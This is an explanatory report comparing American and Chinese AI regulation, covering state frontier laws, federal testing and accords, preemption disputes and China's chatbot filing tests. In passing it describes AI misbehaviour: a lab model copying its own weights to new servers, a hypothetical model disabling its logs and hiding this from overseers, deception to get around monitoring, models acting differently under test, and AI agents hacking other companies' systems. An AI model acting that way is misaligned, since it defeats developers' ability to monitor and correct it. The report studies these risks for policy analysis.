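# How American and Chinese AI regulation may shape the long-run relationship between societies and AI

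## AI regulation, AI risk and the long-run question

AI regulation is the set of laws, official orders, technical standards and voluntary commitments through which governments try to steer how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) and how people use it. American and Chinese regulation matters most because companies in those two countries build most of the world's most capable AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The gap in the technology is much smaller. In the mid-2026 assessments the paper cites, the best Chinese systems trailed the strongest closed American ones by about three to eight months.

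The American federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments from AI companies, while some states have passed binding rules. The Chinese government requires providers to register an algorithm or model with the authorities, and submit test results, before offering it to the public. It also promotes the use of AI across the economy. Over decades, these choices could strongly affect who controls AI in each society and whether people who come to dislike the arrangement can still change it. They could also matter less than the technology or the market. Nobody can observe these long-run effects yet, so a useful comparison has to start from evidence that can be checked now.

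### Models and risks

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of tasks, from writing code to answering medical questions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one when it came out in August 2025, but no longer was by late 2026. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models therefore have to define a category whose members change. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The legislators acknowledged in the law that a less advanced model, or one from a smaller company, might one day pose a catastrophic risk too. They told a state department to review the definition every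 year, starting by January 2027.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a well-known example, R1, in January 2025, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits and risks of such releases. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient data on site, and developers can adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government can act on a company before release, but it cannot control copies in other countries once the weights are public. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight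 models as a shared international problem.

Severe risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as from major cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. For example, a model might give a small group the expert help it needs to make and release a dangerous virus. California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. They excluded harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their names does harm, perhaps to a great many people, but it is not a severe risk in this sense.

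Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, might copy itself to servers its developer doesn't know about and keep running after the developer shuts down the original. Researchers have produced a small part of this in a laboratory. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. Experts disagree widely about how likely anything worse is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time.

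Part of that disagreement may be about words. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that specialists share no clear definition of loss of control. Some definitions in use are stricter than others, so whether a rule covers loss of control depends on which one is meant. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear path back to control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. California's law requires companies to report loss of control of a frontier model only once it has caused death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

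Most of the debate concerns active loss of control, in which an AI system evades or opposes its overseers. Passive loss of control can happen without such behaviour, when people hand over so many important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, that they can no longer take them back. A law that deals well with active loss of control may do nothing about the passive kind.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

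In English, safety means protection from accidents and unintended behaviour, while security means protection from enemies and misuse. In Chinese, the everyday word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), separates them with a test borrowed from two researchers on critical systems. A safety problem is one where the system harms its surroundings, and a security problem is one where something in the surroundings harms the system. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a greater focus on national security and crime, but under the usual translation the two names are identical in Chinese.

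Zhao writes that Chinese engineers understand the difference between safety and security but lack an easy way to express it in writing. They have long translated both words as *anquan*, and lawmakers and standards bodies have since reinforced the habit. The word appears in the Chinese names of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the standards for preventing dangerous failures in car electronics. Zhao wants researchers to use *anbao* (安保) for security instead. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that their colleagues use the two terms interchangeably in English too.

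In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also has a political sense. The 2015 National Security Law, in Decoding China's translation, defines state security to include the absence of threats to "the state's power to govern". So a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern a model that escapes human control, a hacker, or a chatbot that contradicts the government's position on Taiwan.

Comparisons of Chinese and international commitments to AI safety can mislead, because "safety" may cover different risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, saw a strong similarity between the pledge and international thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025)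 urges caution, because ten of the signatories had also contributed to a government standard on AI *anquan* (a word for both safety and security), whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

Both sides are partly right. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* finds that the Chinese regulator spent most of the past five years on political content, and that in roughly the last two it has widened its work to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. A count of Chinese "AI safety" rules that ignores their content will therefore mix controls on political speech with protections against severe risk.

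### Who can make the rules

The US Congress can pass laws that bind the whole country. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, so most federal AI policy comes from the president and the agencies. A president can direct the agencies by executive order, without a vote, and the next president can cancel the order just as easily, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order in January 2025. Agencies use powers that Congress gave them earlier, often with other technologies in mind. They also publish voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

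American states also make their own AI laws. Nearly 40 states took up AI legislation in 2025, according to Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku). Congress can override state laws with a federal one (preemption), but it is doubtful that a president can do so alone. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which leaves the courts to decide which ones stand. Judges also shape the rules through individual cases, and copyright holders had brought more than 70 lawsuits over AI by the end of 2025.

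In China, the Communist Party has ultimate authority over AI regulation. Its commissions give political direction and approval, and according to Sheehan they hold the real power. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, including the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the writing and enforcement of the binding rules, which several ministries usually co-sign. The CAC is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

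A standards committee known as TC260 sits below the CAC. Its technical documents set out what companies should test and how, so much of the practical burden on developers comes from them. The national legislature plays a smaller part. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law, bringing AI into national law for the first time, but a general AI law seems some way off. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, and Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law Recent Developments* reports that the 2025 plan dropped it.

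The Carnegie Endowment (2024) rejects the popular idea that top-down edicts produced China's AI regulation, and Sheehan admits that an outsider's account of rivalries within the bureaucracy is partly informed speculation. Both countries have conflicts over AI rules. In the United States, they end up in lawsuits and in fights between Washington and the states. In China, departments draft rules jointly, which helps align their policies, but companies can still face extra cost and confusion when several departments oversee the same product, as the University of Turku comparison notes.

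### Five questions that can be checked

"The long-run relationship between societies and AI" is too vague to test. It is easier to study as five questions, each with an answer that someone can look up or measure today and again in ten years.

1. Who may build AI? The evidence is whatever a developer needs before it can train or launch a model. A company in China must file a public model with the CAC first. California lets the company go ahead and attaches duties once training passes the computing threshold. Export controls, which are legal limits on sending a technology abroad, matter here as well, because they help decide who can buy advanced chips.

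2. Who answers for harm? Here one looks for a person or company that has to report, pay or face a penalty. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When a stranger has modified an open-weight model for harmful purposes, Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable.

3. How deeply do institutions depend on AI? Heavy use is not yet dependence. A tax office depends on an AI system if it could not do its work for a month without it, and staffing records and past outages would show whether it could. Governments influence this by promoting AI as well as by restraining it.

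4. Can people refuse or contest its decisions? Someone who loses a benefit or a job needs an explanation, and a way to reach an official with the power to override the machine. The answers do not sort neatly by political system. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms gave users new rights and protected gig workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) included access to a human alternative, but it bound nobody.

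5. Can people still correct it? Engineers have to be able to change or stop a system, and the public has to be able to change the rules around it. The engineering side is already getting harder to judge: developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so someone must also check the AI that does the checking. On the political side the worry is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives more costly.

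The answers to these five questions affect one another. For example, a ministry may keep the legal right to switch a system off after dismissing everyone who could do the work by hand. It still has the power of correction on paper, but using it would stop the work, which is passive loss of control on a small scale. Written rules are therefore incomplete evidence. Prabhakar and colleagues score national policies by what the documents provide, and note that the scores do not estimate enforcement or results. The later sections look for evidence of practice as well as text on each question.

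People who have thought about where the American and Chinese systems lead disagree about which question is most pressing. Officials in both governments argue for putting development first and fitting regulation around it. Others argue for binding limits on the most capable models because they consider severe risk the most important thing for a society to prevent. A third group worries more about dependence on AI and the power it concentrates in a few companies or the state. These dangers could grow even if every model worked as its makers intended.

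## How the United States regulates AI risk

The voluntary federal commitments and the binding state laws on AI risk apply mostly to the same few companies. Federal policy has changed direction more than once since 2023, and Donald Trump now wants Congress to override much of the state regulation.

### Federal orders from 2023 to 2026

The nearest thing to a binding federal rule on frontier models was part of Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry and makes wilful refusal a crime. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the government on the training, the security of the weights and the results of its safety tests. It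 did not need permission to release the model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 federal policy actions on infrastructure, innovation and diplomacy, according to CIO Dive. The plan assigns tasks to federal agencies but places no duties on developers.

Trump next moved against state regulation of AI, which Congress had already declined to block. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to the University of Turku comparison. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts at least two failed attempts to block state rules before Trump acted without Congress.

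On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order that used lawsuits and federal funding to discourage state AI laws. It called for a task force to sue states and a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which the commerce secretary had to publish within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies were to consider withholding other grants unless a state promised not to enforce its law. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" forces a company to deceive its customers.

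In March 2026 the administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising a developer when somebody else uses its model unlawfully. The order could not achieve this. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI. The administration also advised against creating a new federal body to make AI rules, preferring to rely on existing agencies and industry standards.

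Together, those two recommendations would take away states' power to regulate how companies build frontier models without giving that power to a federal regulator. The framework's main proposal on severe risk is that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It would place no corresponding duty on developers.

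### Voluntary testing before release

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. Officials drafted an order under which companies could let the government test powerful models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled a few hours before the ceremony. He had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a shorter version, with 30 days instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

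Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

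PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes this as vetting for up to a month before public release. But in the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days, or none, would still be within the scheme. The order has no penalty for staying out, and Trump added a clause to prevent officials from reading it as authority for compulsory licensing.

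Trump's 2026 order only partly resembles Biden's arrangement, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) finds the two closely alike. Biden made companies report on tests they had run themselves, while Trump's order lets officials test the model directly, which could reveal much more. But Biden's rule was compulsory and covered more than cyber risk. A model that could help somebody make a biological virus but had no special hacking ability would not be a covered model under the 2026 order.

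Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August to settle the details of the scheme, but the government has not published the resulting rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company has followed the rules, which makes it hard to judge how the scheme works in practice.

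The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, does the more established federal testing. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models for security risks by agreement with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sheehan considers its staff technically skilled and its testing sophisticated, and wants the government to expand such direct work with companies. But the Center cannot require developers to submit models, and it cannot stop a release. The June order does not mention the Center and gives its parent agency only a consulting role. No statute establishes the Center, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress.

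### The White House Accord

By September 2026, pressure for firmer regulation had grown after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. Trump responded with another voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI.) Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it at a meeting on 29 September. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon also attended, but the Hindustan Times reports that they did not sign.

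The signatories promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from getting into computer systems without permission.
2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and get problems fixed.
3. An external auditor. Somebody independent of the company assesses whether the controls and the monitoring operate properly.
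4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the whole arrangement and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

Large companies already handle their financial accounts in roughly this way, but the law requires listed companies to have financial audits, while the AI audits are only promised. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Its signatories also disagree about how far it should lead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who remains an outside adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord mentions turning the commitments into law only as something that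 may make sense "over time".

The Accord originally set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls in place. The commitment on boards is less firm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

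The dates make it possible to check compliance on simple points, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the audit is harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own policies.

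The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could expose them to antitrust suits. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed such suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

Federal policy could still become stricter. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Its questions include whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice chairs, said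 that the government would not "just sit around" and wait for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that officials might check the auditors' findings and take enforcement action, and he pointed to product-liability law as an existing tool.

### The binding laws in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act three months later, after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. Under both laws, a company writes and publishes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

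| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
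| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The main document under SB 53 is the "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights from theft and how much it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the risk that a model evades oversight while the company's own staff are using it. The company must review the framework every year, and may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security from the public version.

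In SB 53, legislators let each company set its own level of safety. One developer may promise to withhold any model that gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to add filters. Both comply if they do what they wrote. This makes the law easy to adapt as the technology changes, but it also rewards vague promises, because they are hard to break.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten version dropped that prohibition. Neither state can now use these laws to stop a release in advance. Illinois has since gone further than either by requiring safety audits, and in October 2026 California set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that hires an auditor because of the Accord may therefore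 soon be legally required to have one.

### From training to release in California

Suppose a company in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue starts to train a model in February 2027. It uses 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, the training passes SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 58 days. Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer from the start of training, because it intends to cross that threshold.

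The company needs no permit to begin. It must publish its framework on its website and follow it. The law protects staff from retaliation if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and the company must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

In May the engineers begin using an early version of the model to write code. The public cannot use it yet, but the company must now send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few American legal requirements that apply before a model is released. It matters because an AI system could escape control while still inside the company that built it.

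Suppose a company's AI model turns off the logs that record its actions and hides this from its overseers. If this happens during ordinary work and not in a test, the company must judge whether it materially raises catastrophic risk. If it does, the company has 15 days to report it to California, and New York's 72-hour limit may also apply. Because the company makes this judgement first, officials may never hear of a case it considers minor.

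By August the model is ready, and tests show that it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. SB 53 does not forbid the release. But if the company's framework promised special safeguards for such a model and the company releases it without them, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, about four and a half hours of this company's revenue. Embarrassment and the risk that a plaintiff's lawyer would use the broken promise against the company may well deter it more than the fine. The company can also weaken its framework before the release, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

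On or before the day of release, the company publishes a report on the model's intended uses, the results of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It releases the model without waiting for a reply. The federal steps are all optional. The company could have asked the NSA whether the model was covered, let officials test it for up to 30 days before partners got it, and worked with the Center. If it had signed the Accord, it would also answer to an auditor and a board committee, but not to a regulator.

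### The dispute over preemption

Preemption would change that example a great deal. The administration has tried to get some of the same effect through the courts. In January 2026, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force Trump had ordered. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, it was to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal. The second argument looks weak for frontier safety, where there are hardly any federal regulations for a state law to conflict with.

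The first big case began in April 2026, when xAI sued to block a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating unlawfully in areas such as hiring and health care. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, and the court allowed it. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes both complaints. The Justice Department argued that Colorado was itself compelling discrimination, because the law allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity. xAI argued, among other things, that the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.

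Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), so the case is unlikely to settle how far a state's AI rules can reach. A developer could also make xAI's argument about out-of-state conduct against SB 53. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a federal judge was weighing whether to suspend the ban.

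The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it has kept the means to do so. A task force it announced in November takes over the work of the earlier one and coordinates the government's civil suits over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Only Congress can remove the state laws outright. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill. For three years, it would bar states from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would face binding federal duties, with independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For the company in San Francisco, a month-long breach could cost $30 million instead of $1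 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

The sponsors later divided the package and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI had proposed much the same in June, in a plan that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A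 company may prefer one national version of SB 53 to several increasingly different state versions.

The November elections weakened the case for a trade, at least for Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reworked version would let California keep or add stronger rules, which the June draft would not allow.

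Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The new majority would also have difficulty passing laws alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). Trump has asked for a law that limits the states, so a bill that lets them go further would probably need Republican support. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws stay in force.

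## How China regulates AI risk

China's central government writes the country's AI rules itself, one problem at a time, so there is no fight over preemption. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations by June 2026. Under the most demanding, a company must test a chatbot and get the regulator's approval before releasing it to the public, but most of the tests check for content the government prohibits. Chinese officials also take loss of control seriously, but they address it mainly in nonbinding documents.

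### Small, fast, flexible

The Chinese government's catchphrase for its method of regulating AI is *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". Sheehan explains that officials pick a narrow problem, regulate it quickly and reuse tools from the previous regulation. They leave many details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write.

The first regulation, from March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos, news or products a person sees in an app. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Party worried that personalised feeds would push aside the top stories its officials had approved. Companies had to register their algorithms with the CAC, the internet regulator, and platforms added an option to turn off personalised recommendations. A second regulation, from January 2023, covered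 deepfakes and other synthetic media. It introduced labels for AI-generated content and real-name registration for deepfake services.

Some of these rules were too vague to enforce. It is hard to prove, for example, that a platform has failed to "actively transmit positive energy". But the CAC ended up with a working registry and staff who had dealt with AI companies and learned which information was worth asking for.

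ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that developers could not realistically obey. The draft required them to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied more quietly. The final version, which took effect in August 2023, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The timing helped the critics because Chinese models were behind American ones, the economy was weak, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, had gained enough influence to sign the regulation second, after the CAC.

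Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen control over AI when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The next big regulation fits this pattern, since the government adopted its labelling measures in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 had restored official confidence. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a machine-readable tag in the file's metadata. Later rules also cover job losses and the psychological effects of human-like chatbots.

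The regulators had only a crude grasp of the technology when they began meeting companies in 2022. Sheehan finds that years of designing tests and reviewing results have made their enforcement quicker and more reasonable. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan treat the increase as a sign that officials had become more confident about controlling what models write. More companies may also have applied, so the figures alone don't show that the check became easier to pass.

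### One chatbot, from training data to launch

Under the 2023 regulation, a company that wants to offer a text chatbot to the Chinese public must test the model and register it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the tests. The website Tech Jack Solutions lists this standard as recommended, whereas the one on labelling is mandatory. But the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have a hard time persuading the CAC to accept its filing.

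The standard names 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by sex, age or region. Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical information.

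The company starts with its sources of training data. Before it collects anything from a web forum, it must check a random sample of the posts. If more than 5% contain prohibited material, it must leave the forum out. It repeats the check on what it has collected from other sources. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the drafters didn't specify a number. It also needs people's consent to use their personal information.

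Next, the company filters all the data and tests the result. Staff read at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

The company also builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw bad answers out of the model, and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them on the 17 risks. The company can divide the remaining questions among the risks as it likes.

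It then needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. The second bank has to include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the chatbot may refuse no more than one in twenty of the sampled questions. This limit rules out training the chatbot to avoid politics altogether, because the authorities want acceptable answers on these subjects.

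| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% prohibited content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
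| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Accounts of the Chinese system often mention only one of these figures. Sheehan, for instance, writes that models must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of the questions. That is the pass mark for the main test, where an answer counts as correct if it contains none of the 31 risks.

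The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the document by the standards committee TC260 from which the 2025 standard grew, describes the report that goes to the authorities. For each requirement, the company says whether it complies and attaches evidence. If the company did its own testing, three people in positions of responsibility sign the report, including its legal representative. A company that misses a requirement can still submit the report with an explanation and a plan to fix the problem, but the overall verdict drops to "partially met".

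In practice, a company that files must wait for permission. According to Sheehan, some companies waited several months in the early days, and others moved into industrial uses of AI instead after seeing the requirements. The CAC also sends specialised teams to audit compliance. Singer and Sheehan report that these teams focus on how reliably a model gives appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions.

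Once it has approval, the company can launch the chatbot. It must tell users about the chatbot's limitations, take complaints, and let people stop the company from training on their conversations. If that option is in a menu, it must take no more than four clicks. The company must also use software to scan what users type, and suspend the service for anyone who keeps entering prohibited material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose a limit and announce it.

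Staff keep monitoring the chatbot after launch, and the company updates its list of at least 10,000 prohibited keywords every week. After an "important" update to the model, the company has to repeat its safety assessment in-house. The standard doesn't define an important update, so a company that improves its model a little every week has some freedom to decide when to test again.

### What the tests leave out

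The 31 risks do not include a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, or a model escaping its developer's control. Some test questions may touch on these dangers by accident. A company might well include a request for bomb-making instructions under "promotion of terrorism", and a model trained to refuse it would probably refuse some similar requests. The standard also requires ordinary security measures, such as regular checks for hidden backdoors in the model. But a company can pass every test without finding out how much information about biological viruses its model can provide, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

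In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or pass mark to this advice. The 2025 standard omits the advice, though it keeps most of the earlier tests and adds detail.

The pass marks would be too lenient for severe risks in any case. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Chinese officials may have relaxed a little because a chatbot's forbidden remark about Taiwan, for example, reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. On that reasoning, a 10% failure rate is tolerable. But a single correct set of instructions for making a dangerous virus could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a model that gave them out one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

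The tests also apply only to services for the public. If the Hangzhou company kept its strongest model for its own engineers, the standard would not cover it, even if the model wrote most of the company's code. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use but requires no approval before release. Chinese officials can hold back a chatbot's launch, but they use this power mainly to prevent chatbots from producing text they prohibit.

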